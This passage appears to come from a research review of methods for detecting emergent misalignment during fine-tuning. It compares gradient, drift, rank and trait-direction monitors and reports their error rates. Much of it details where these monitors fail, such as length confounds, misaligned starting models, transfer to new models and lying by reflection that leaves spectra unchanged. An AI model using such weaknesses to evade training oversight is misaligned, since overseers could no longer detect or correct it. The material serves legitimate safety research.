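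A gradient peak might also have a harmless cause. LoRA training normally starts with $b$ at zero. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the gradients for the two parts of the adapter are

$$\nabla_b = Ga, \qquad \nabla_a = G^{\top}b.$$

At first $\nabla_a$ is zero because $b$ is zero. It grows as $b$ grows, and both gradients shrink once the model fits its data and $G$ becomes small. The total gradient norm can therefore rise and fall early in training whatever the training data contain. To show that a peak signals misalignment, researchers would need to compare it with the peaks from the same adapter trained on harmless answers of similar length.

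### Behaviour that changes after the gradient peak

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the timing more closely. They borrowed the idea of an order parameter from physics, where it is a quantity that shows which phase a material is in, as magnetisation does for iron. Their order parameters were plain-English descriptions of a model's answers, which a language model judged. They used a statistical measure of the difference between answers to locate the transition and identify which traits had changed.

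*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that the gradient norm peaked well before the behaviour changed. This is the best evidence that an internal signal can come first. But the result comes from runs that were known to become misaligned, so it doesn't show how often a similar peak appears in harmless runs. An operator watching live would also have to recognise the peak before seeing the rest of the curve.

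Much of the behavioural change may also have had little to do with misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift and degraded last, after style and persona had changed. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* instead describes the traits as changing at the same time. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, a monitor could react early because the model has picked up the style of its training data, which also happens in harmless fine-tuning.

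### An attempt to reproduce the transition

Rao and colleagues tested whether these signals return when training misaligns a model, realigns it and misaligns it again. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In some runs they trained on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and in others they used the opposite order. They tried a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter applied throughout the model.

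In the first risky phase, the rank-one adapter's direction measure spiked at step 200. The spike did not recur in later phases, and Rao and colleagues found no correlation between it and the misalignment rate. The measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was learning risky or safe answers, and the swings grew larger in later phases. An alarm based on these swings would therefore have gone off even while the model was becoming safer.

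The gradient norm was no more useful. In the rank-32 run, Rao and colleagues saw a peak near step 200, which they considered spurious, and spikes when they switched datasets, but no other clear peak. Gradients were generally smaller during safe training. They suggest this may mean that the model resists misalignment, but it could also be because the safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, and averaging the loss over more words tends to make its gradient smaller.

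In the original runs, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and further risky training did not make it misaligned again. Length also explained this behavioural result, because the model could become misaligned again after Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match the risky ones. A monitor calibrated on the original runs might therefore have detected answer length instead of misalignment. The same problem could arise whenever the harmful and harmless datasets differ in length or format.

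This is strong evidence against a universal signal but weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues' original result. Rao and colleagues compared the rotation of the rank-one adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 runs, and their gradient curve also comes from rank 32. They report testing behaviour at every 25th checkpoint. With a checkpoint every five steps, that would be once every 125 steps, which is too rare to rule out a signal that comes shortly before misalignment, although they also report some results from just after a switch. They describe misalignment as jumping as soon as risky training began. If so, the spike at step 200 came too late to be a warning.

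Other experiments differ in ways that could affect how sudden the onset looks.

| Experiment | Models | Harmful data | Adapter | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Several families | Harmful advice | Rank 1 | Abrupt change in weights and behaviour |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Mainly financial advice | Ranks 1 and 32 | No internal change that predicted behaviour |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, 4 to 671 billion parameters | Insecure code, medical advice | Rank 32 | Late with code, early with medical advice |

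The results are compatible if a rank-one adapter sometimes turns sharply as it settles on a direction, while a larger adapter can learn several changes at once. Nobody has tested this by training both kinds of adapter on the same harmful and harmless data and measuring behaviour every few steps. Until someone does, operators can treat a rotation as a reason to examine a run more closely, but they cannot rely on one to appear.

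### Misalignment that increases gradually

Misalignment usually rises smoothly as training loss falls. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4 on several kinds of harmful data. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the reduction in training loss. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on one dataset and found no run that learned the task as well as the others while staying much better aligned.

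A measure that changes smoothly with loss can still change abruptly over training time, because loss sometimes drops quickly, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues saw in some runs. Developers already record training loss at every step, so a geometric alarm that only detected these drops would add little.

To find when misalignment began, Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model for about 40 steps and looked for the last checkpoint at which the version trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 with both seeds, and alignment then fell sharply in the run they plotted. In Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so the time of onset can differ considerably between seeds even with the same model and data.

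On average, the models had reached 93% of their final skill at writing insecure code by the last checkpoint before they became measurably misaligned. This fits the logarithmic pattern that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found. If each halving of the loss adds a similar amount of misalignment, a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 late in training adds about as much as an earlier fall from 1.0 to 0.5, even though the later fall looks tiny on an ordinary loss curve.

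With harmful medical advice, misalignment began much earlier, at about 39% of task progress on average. Stopping early enough to avoid it would have left every run with less than 90% of the task skill. The early onset is partly because the test covered human safety, which the training data directly concerned. A warning for the medical runs would have to come early in training, when harmless fine-tuning also changes the model quickly. The medical runs that also became untruthful usually did so after becoming misaligned, but the order can reverse. One DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run on insecure code became less truthful at step 3 and was not measurably misaligned until after step 36, so a warning timed to precede misalignment could come too late to prevent a loss of truthfulness.

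These onset times also depend on how much data the behavioural test collects. A checkpoint counts as safe if the test cannot detect a significant difference, and a larger test could detect smaller differences. If a test finds no misaligned answers among 400 independent ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence, or thousands of harmful answers in a million conversations. Some of the apparent lead time may therefore come from a behavioural test that was too small.

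### Small doses of harmful data

Another way to look for an early signal is to vary the amount of harmful data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. They analysed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

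This feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, but misalignment first appeared in the behavioural test at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Strengthening the feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the harmfully fine-tuned models, so it plays a causal role. Its activity also separated all the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main comparison.

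The signal was more sensitive than the test, but it did not necessarily come earlier in training. Each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the experiment doesn't show the order of events within a run. A model trained on 5% bad data might never have become misaligned, however long the training continued. Flagging that model would be useful to someone checking a dataset for bad examples, but someone who wanted only to catch misaligned models might call it a false positive.

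The toxic persona feature is also much more specific than rank or drift. The researchers reduced 2.1 million features to 1,000 by looking for increased activity in misaligned models, then used steering to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. This search required examples of the behaviour. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance.

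A small exploratory experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters found a similar gap using a simpler statistic. The researcher trained models on medical advice that was 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% bad, then compared each model's layer-12 activations with those of a model trained only on good advice. The cosine distance with 10% bad advice was already 45% of its value with only bad advice, and with 5% it was 28%. Answers to open-ended questions showed a meaningful amount of misalignment only at 100% bad advice, while answers to questions optimised to expose it did so from 50%.

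These numbers probably make the signal look more specific than it is. Two models trained only on good advice with different seeds would also differ, and this variation may account for part of the 28%. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so 28% and 45% of the full distance correspond to about 53% and 67% of the full angle. It is unlikely that 5% of the harmful data caused more than half of the harmful change. Much of the movement more likely reflects run-to-run variation or a response that levels off quickly as the amount of harmful data increases. The experiment used little computing power and only one kind of advice, and it has not been repeated on other models.

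### Why a nearby direction may carry the signal

There is a plausible reason why narrow training should change some internal directions before others. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that strengthening a feature needed for the training data also strengthens harmful features that lie close to it. Suppose training moves a hidden state by a distance $\delta$ along a unit direction $u$. Its component along a harmful unit direction $w$ then changes by

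$$\delta\,(u\cdot w).$$

If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, a movement of 10 along the first also produces a movement of 3 along the second, even if the data contain no examples of the second behaviour.

Minegishi and colleagues tested this idea in five models from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families. Features associated with data that cause misalignment were closer to harmful features than those associated with other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random. This result is better evidence for the idea than the distances alone. It also suggests that a developer could screen the data before training, which would give earlier warning than any checkpoint monitor.

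The general statistics could easily miss such a change. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every hidden state, the covariance of the hidden states, and therefore their effective rank, stays the same as long as the monitor doesn't rescale the tokens. Drift does detect the shift, but can't distinguish a shift towards harmful behaviour from one towards a new writing style.

A monitor given the harmful direction could avoid this problem. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models misaligned by different datasets had converged on similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that Qwen2.5-3B models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice shared three of the five attention heads that contributed most to their misalignment directions. Restoring the original outputs of each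 model's five heads cut misalignment from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 39% to 23% in the medical one. The test used only nine prompts, but the reductions were larger than those from replacing random heads.

The agreement between directions breaks down when the training data differ in format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared directions from models trained on advice with directions from models trained on code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. A monitor built from one kind of harmful data could therefore miss another kind or even report an improvement.

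Li, Dai and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's hidden states. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. An operator cannot use the distance to determine whether a run is harmful, because a harmless dataset has a centre too. But it could help in choosing a reference text, since prompts far from the training data may show little change even when the model is misaligned on other prompts.

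### Why the overall layout may not change

Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, mapped the directions that represent personality traits in models, including the Big Five and others such as evil and sycophancy. The overall arrangement of these directions was highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes. A monitor that compared only the angles between them would therefore probably have raised no alarm.

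Yet the directions that separate good from bad social traits still affected behaviour. When Aneja and colleagues removed them, misalignment rose above 40%, and amplifying them brought it below 3%. Directions taken from the original model also worked in the harmful fine-tunes without adjustment. This suggests that harmful training leaves the trait directions in place but changes the model's position along them.

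A monitor could define several trait directions before fine-tuning and measure how far each checkpoint moves along them. This requires choosing the traits and learning which movements are dangerous, so it is less simple than an unlabelled statistic. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. It raised an alarm no later than the behavioural test in 20 of 24 dangerous runs.

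## Monitoring emergent misalignment in four models

Nghiem and colleagues scored their monitor and several statistics that take less compute on the same 468 checkpoints. The monitor, which tracks movement along seven trait directions, missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, while drift size missed 24.0% at the same false positive rate. But every statistic relied on labelled runs, and even the best monitor usually raised its alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test.

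### How the monitor works

The seven traits are honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues prepared five system prompts (instructions placed before the user's question) to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite. For example, one harmlessness prompt instructs the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its counterpart instructs it to help regardless of the harm.

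Running the original model on each system prompt with the same 30 questions yields 150 hidden states from prompts for the trait and 150 from prompts against it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction $d_j$. All the hidden states come from one middle layer, and the directions stay fixed throughout fine-tuning.

At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 prompts on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, including 15 that press it to agree or comply. It writes no answers. If $\bar h^{(t)}$ is the average hidden state over these prompts at step $t$, the movement along trait $j$ is

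$$\Delta_j^{(t)} = \frac{d_j\cdot\big(\bar h^{(t)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)}{\|\bar h^{(0)}\|}.$$

A value of −0.2 for honesty means the average hidden state has moved away from honesty by a fifth of its original length. Such a change can show up on neutral prompts because fine-tuning also affects the model on topics outside the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that hidden states shifted in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts.

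In the last step, a random forest predicts the misalignment rate from the seven numbers by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. The alarm sounds when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate forest for each model, using calibration runs whose misalignment they had already measured.

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all fine-tuned with LoRA. The calibration data were insecure code, school mathematics, bad medical advice and examples of compliance with harmful requests. The test data were subtle misinformation, risky financial advice and number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666. There were three seeds for each model and test dataset, giving 36 test runs with 13 checkpoints each. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

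### What the 6% threshold means

A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The test had 72 open-ended questions with one answer each, so when all the answers were usable, a checkpoint needed at least five misaligned answers to count as dangerous. This is a small sample. If a model's true misalignment rate is 6%, the measured rate will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points.

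Some harmless training data can bring a model close to this threshold. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.88% after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological ones. A model with a true rate of 5.88% would give at least five misaligned answers out of 72 about 42% of the time. A "dangerous" label near the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the training data were harmful.

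The labels did not depend much on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers that GPT-4o had judged, it put each of the 36 final checkpoints on the same side of the threshold as GPT-4o had. The monitor's decisions also agreed 96.4% of the time with labels from a separate 140-prompt safety test.

A single misalignment rate combines different kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight kinds, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and found that models with nearly equal overall rates could have very different profiles. The rate also leaves out most of what people mean by a jailbroken model. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on a standard test of harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mainly appears as harmful answers to harmless questions. A monitor fitted to this rate may therefore miss a loss of refusal.

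### Seven traits compared with cheaper statistics

The table shows results for the seven traits using the random forest as the regressor (the fitted model that predicts the misalignment rate). For most of the other statistics, Nghiem and colleagues chose the regressor that missed the fewest dangerous test checkpoints, which gives those statistics a slight advantage.

| Statistic | Regressor | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
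|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| LoRA norm, per layer | Linear | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components | Linear | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Drift norm | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Linear | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
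| LoRA norm, single number | Random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The drift norm is the length of $\bar h^{(t)}-\bar h^{(0)}$, so it uses the same hidden states as the seven traits but ignores the direction in which they changed. Both statistics flagged five safe checkpoints, but the traits missed four dangerous ones and the drift norm missed 52. More than half of those 52 came from Llama trained on misinformation, so the drift norm's average miss rate of 24% is too high for some models and too low for others. With only 36 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 12% to 39%.

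A single LoRA norm detected emergent misalignment no better than training loss did. Using a separate norm for each layer reduced the miss rate from 50.2% to 17.1%, so the location of a weight change provided information beyond its total size.

Training loss failed for a different reason. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that it usually falls as misalignment rises within one harmful dataset. But it also falls when a model learns a harmless dataset well. Of the 40 false alarms from training loss, 24 came from the number sequences, which never made any model dangerous.

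The persona vector, a direction built from a model's own evil and helpful answers, was the only other statistic to miss fewer than 5% of dangerous checkpoints, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The principal components, the seven directions along which the calibration checkpoints drifted most, had the same false positive rate as the drift norm and missed fewer dangerous checkpoints. Computing them doesn't require choosing any traits.

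The choice of directions matters more than their number. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with seven largely unrelated to alignment, such as verbosity, formality and humour, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed 43.9% with seven random directions, but only 2.8% with honesty alone.

It is hard to know in advance which traits will work. Harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness had the best worst-case score of any three traits on the calibration data, but missed 63 test checkpoints, including every dangerous one from Llama. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility missed only four. The rankings of the traits by importance were also almost uncorrelated between models.

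Most of the movement was along one axis, which ran roughly from harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty to power-seeking and confidence. It accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the seven numbers across the final calibration checkpoints. Some of this pattern comes from overlap between the trait directions. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the measured movements with random ones of the same size, the largest axis still accounted for up to 54.5% of the variance in 95% of trials. Distance along the dominant axis alone missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the smaller differences between traits contributed a good deal to detection.

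### The labels behind unsupervised statistics

The table doesn't show what an operator could achieve without labels. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a regressor to 156 checkpoints with measured misalignment rates, even when the alarm used only the drift norm or the principal components. The regressor learned how much drift the model could undergo before becoming dangerous. This step also improves the AUROC figures, because it puts four models with different typical drifts on one scale.

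The choice of regressor mattered about as much as the choice of features. With gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, a monitor using the seven traits missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. With a linear regressor, it missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. The same linear method did better overall with the principal components, missing 18.0% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 2.0% of safe ones.

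Nghiem and colleagues left out each calibration dataset in turn and tested the regressors on it. Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.916 and the random forest 0.889. An operator who relied on these scores would have chosen gradient boosting and received almost six times as many false alarms on the test data as with the random forest.

The monitor also needed calibration data that resembled the harmful data it was tested on. Two of the three test datasets contain harmful advice, as does the medical dataset used for calibration. When the medical dataset was used for testing instead, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

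A later analysis helps explain these failures. Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful advice from the calibration data but added a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints, compared with 68.0% without the sports data. Without that dataset, Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous calibration checkpoints. A random forest averages the rates in its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate above the highest one there, and the monitor could not have raised an alarm for either model. Mistral still had 65 dangerous calibration checkpoints from code and harmful compliance, and its monitor missed only 1.9% of dangerous advice checkpoints.

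Calibrating the monitor for one model required labelling up to 11,232 answers (12 runs, 13 checkpoints and 72 questions), and the judge scored each answer once for alignment and once for coherence. After that, monitoring a checkpoint takes only 115 prompts, seven projections and one prediction. But an operator who would otherwise test every checkpoint saves no work overall until the monitor has covered about 12 more runs of similar length.

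In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) reports a detector that needs no labelled examples of harm. It subtracts the starting model's hidden states from a checkpoint's, passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, discards features that seem to reflect writing style, and uses the squared length of what remains as its score. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this score separated models trained on partly harmful medical advice from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. At 1%, a method that exaggerates the changes in a model's output found no harmful answers.

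Parekh looks for contaminated training data, while Nghiem and colleagues look for models that already misbehave. A monitor that detects contaminated data perfectly could therefore produce many false positives when used to detect misbehavior. Parekh's method also requires a fine-tune known to be clean, to compare with each checkpoint.

The gap between contaminated and clean models grew only from 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data to 3.67 with 20%. If the harmful examples caused the gap, twenty times as many should have widened it considerably, unless the effect levels off almost at once. Some other difference between the clean and contaminated runs may have contributed to the gap.

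Parekh also tested whether such scores could identify individual harmful prompts. Drift size alone had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the full method. The change in the model's next-token probabilities also had an AUROC of 0.96 and doesn't require an autoencoder, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate statistics.

### Harmless answers to the same prompts

In the main test, all 12 runs that stayed safe used number sequences, and all 24 that became dangerous used misinformation or financial advice, so a statistic could score well just by telling number sequences from the other data. The number sequences also lowered the overall false positive rate. All five of the trait monitor's false alarms came from the 95 safe checkpoints in the other runs, where the rate was 5.3%.

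Nghiem and colleagues addressed this with a matched control. They took 1,000 prompts per seed from the extreme sports dataset, whose original answers endorse reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained each model separately on each set of answers. The table shows the final misalignment rates and the approximate length of the seven-number drift vector.

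| Model | Misalignment, dangerous answers | Misalignment, harmless answers | Drift, dangerous answers | Drift, harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.5% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

In Llama, harmless training produced 72% as much drift as dangerous training. Llama's drift from harmless training was also larger than the drift from dangerous training in any of the other three models. No single cutoff for drift size can therefore work for all four models, because a cutoff low enough to catch Mistral's dangerous runs would also flag Llama's harmless ones.

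Within each model, the harmful runs still ended with more drift than the harmless ones, so a cutoff set for that model could separate these final checkpoints. The cutoff would be less reliable with other data. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the dominant axis, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the one trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on misinformation.

Longer harmless training can also cause false alarms. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on 5,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, no model became dangerous at any point, but an alarm based only on distance along the dominant axis still flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

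A model can also become more harmful while its drift stays almost the same. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while holding its drift down. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% between two checkpoints with almost equal drift. The size of the drift is therefore a usable sign of harm only when compared with drift in similar harmless runs of the same model.

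The seven-number profile did much better than drift size alone. In Llama, drift after harmless training was 72% as large as drift after dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across the control's 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The six dangerous checkpoints it missed had measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, so each would have counted as safe with one or two fewer misaligned answers.

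This is the best evidence that the profile reflects the content of the answers as well as the amount of training. The prompts were identical, so the subject of the questions can't explain the difference. The two sets of answers may still differ in length or style, the problem that misled Rao and colleagues in their first runs.

The control also shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee accurate warnings, because the 6% cutoff can be in the wrong place even when the ranking is almost perfect. With a linear regressor, the seven traits ranked Mistral's checkpoints perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the regressor predicted more than 6% misalignment for every safe checkpoint and flagged all 45. In Qwen, it had an AUROC of 0.993 but missed all eight dangerous checkpoints.

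### Timing

The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came at the same checkpoint where the behavioural test crossed 6%. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in the other four. Its lead averaged 0.4 steps, with a median of zero, and ranged from 20 steps early to 10 steps late.

Most of the useful leads came from the risky financial advice dataset, where the alarm preceded the behavioural crossing by an average of 10 steps in Llama and 3.3 in Qwen, with no lead in Mistral or Gemma. An alarm before the crossing counts as a false positive even if the run later becomes dangerous, so the four early alarms overlap with the false positives. All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, and none of the 12 runs that stayed safe triggered an alarm, so an operator might regard all five as correct warnings.

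A one-checkpoint lead in either direction may be noise, because the behavioural crossing depends on 72 answers. A model whose true rate of misaligned answers is just above 6% can easily give four at one checkpoint and six at the next. A larger test might also show an earlier onset, which would mean that some of the alarms counted as simultaneous were late.

Nghiem and colleagues accordingly describe the monitor as a way to screen checkpoints that takes little compute, rather than as a consistent advance warning. It is still useful, because an operator who would otherwise run the behavioural test only at the end of training could test a flagged checkpoint immediately and stop the run.

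### Where calibration stops working

The low error rates apply to the models and training method used for calibration. The table shows what happened when one part of the setting changed. The last column gives the result after Nghiem and colleagues changed the threshold or refitted the regressor.

| Change | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
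| None | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 | |
| Reworded trait prompts | 8.8% | 2.0% | 0.984 | 4.6% missed with a new threshold |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.931 | 8.9% missed with a new threshold |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.992 | 0.0% missed when refitted |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.832 | 16.4% missed when refitted |
| Misaligned starting model | 100.0% | 0.0% | | Every safe checkpoint flagged when refitted |

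Full fine-tuning moved the hidden states in nearly the same direction as LoRA but much faster. Movement along the dominant axis levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. The monitor predicted rates that were too low for the full fine-tuning runs. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% caught more than half of the missed checkpoints, but Nghiem and colleagues found the 3.5% threshold using labels from those same runs, so an operator would have to label some full fine-tuning runs before setting it.

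Results for the two 14-billion-parameter models show that size alone does not determine whether a monitor transfers. With random forest regressors fitted to the four smaller models, the monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 but none of the 55 in Qwen2.5 14B, even though the calibration included a smaller Qwen model. The linear regressor had performed worst in the original setting but was the safest to transfer here, missing 34.5% of the dangerous Qwen checkpoints.

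Refitting on Qwen 14B's own runs brought the missed share down to 16.4% without any false alarms. That makes the monitor usable again, but it requires a new set of labelled runs. The operator also needs a way to tell that the old monitor has failed, because a failed monitor that never raises an alarm looks the same as a working one watching safe runs.

The monitor measures movement from the starting model, so every $\Delta_j$ is zero at step 0 even if that model is already badly misaligned. In nine test runs that started from misaligned models, the alarm never sounded. With the threshold for both danger and the alarm set at 5% or 10%, a refitted monitor flagged every checkpoint. At 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones, but a threshold that high would treat some badly misaligned models as safe. An operator could partly avoid the problem of a misaligned starting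 model by running the behavioural test on it before relying on any measure of drift.

Longer training was easier to handle. For runs of 626 steps, Nghiem and colleagues built an alarm from distance along the dominant axis, the step number and the ratio of the two, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. This alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint, and it flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones in Gemma and none in the other three models. But a similar alarm based on all seven traits and the step number flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints, even though the extra traits had helped in short runs.

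The simpler alarm still depended on a well-chosen threshold. It went off when the estimated probability of danger exceeded 50%. A threshold of 40% would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and a threshold of 60% would have missed a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones.

### Effective rank and anisotropy

The main baselines did not include anisotropy or effective rank, so the comparison does not show how either would have performed. The principal components in the table cannot replace them because they describe the directions in which the average hidden state moves between checkpoints, whereas effective rank and anisotropy describe how hidden states spread out within one checkpoint. Both statistics could have been computed from hidden states on the 115 prompts with almost no extra work.

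The closest available evidence concerns the rank of weight updates. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers. Most of the others came from preference training with reversed labels, which taught the model to favour the more harmful or less helpful answer.

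In a pilot with seven adapters, averaging over all layers made a damaged model look safe. After 600 steps of reversed preference training, the norm, effective rank and stable rank were all within 4% of their healthy averages, although the model's behaviour had changed more than at any earlier step. A classifier given separate values for each layer could still tell healthy adapters from damaged ones. But the healthy adapters came from a different training method, so the classifier may have detected the training method rather than the harm.

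Paul also compared the two kinds of reversed preferences, which is a fairer test because the training settings were identical. With six adapters, rank and entropy features separated the two kinds perfectly, while norms had an AUROC of 0.275. In the main experiment, the directions of the updates carried about ten times as much weight in the classifier as the rank features and 30 times as much as the norms. The norm was informative only once the kind of damage was known. Among adapters trained towards harmful answers, the rank correlation between the norm and compliance with harmful requests was about 0.99, partly because both increase with the number of training steps.

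## Fine-tunes that erode honesty

A model that gives a false answer is dishonest if it represents the answer as false, and mistaken if it represents the answer as true. The answer alone doesn't show which has happened. Dishonesty and error should affect hidden states differently, but neither needs to change rank, anisotropy or weight norms by much. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these three statistics gives warning of lost honesty. The nearest evidence concerns drift on particular facts and movement along directions that researchers chose in advance.

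### What lies and mistakes would do to the spectrum

In many models, a direction $u$ separates the hidden states of true statements from those of false ones. Imagine a fine-tune that makes a model lie consistently by reversing each hidden state's component along $u$, a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h - 2\,(u\cdot h)\,u.$$

Suppose fine-tuning made a model assert the opposite of what it did before by reversing one direction in its representations. This change is a reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles, so the eigenvalues, both kinds of effective rank, the average cosine and CKA would stay the same. Drift would show the change, but only in layers where the reversal occurred. Real fine-tuning would also alter the style of the answers, which could change the spectral statistics.

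Fine-tuning that makes a model mistaken about facts could be just as hard to detect. Suppose true statements lie at $+m$ along a direction $u$ and equally many false ones lie at $-m$, which adds $m^2$ to the variance along $u$. If the fine-tuned model represents some false statements as true and equally many true ones as false, those statements swap positions and the variance stays the same. If it represents every statement as true, the two groups merge and the $m^2$ disappears, but this changes the variance in only one direction among thousands. In both cases, drift on the affected facts would rise if the reference text mentions them.

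### Knowledge that survives fine-tuning

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured dishonesty in the narrow sense. One of their tests, MASK, takes a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, for example when told to sell a product. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.3 for honesty on one part of MASK after fine-tuning on wrong mathematics, compared with 56.9 after fine-tuning on correct mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding 1% of bad medical advice to ordinary instruction data lowered honesty by 25% relative to the original model.

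General ability barely declined. With 20% bad data, Llama's MMLU score was 69.5, compared with 69.8 with no bad data, and its mathematics and programming scores rose slightly. A monitor for lost capability would have had little to detect. Results on a second test, DeceptionBench, were less consistent, since Llama deceived less often with 5% bad data than with none.

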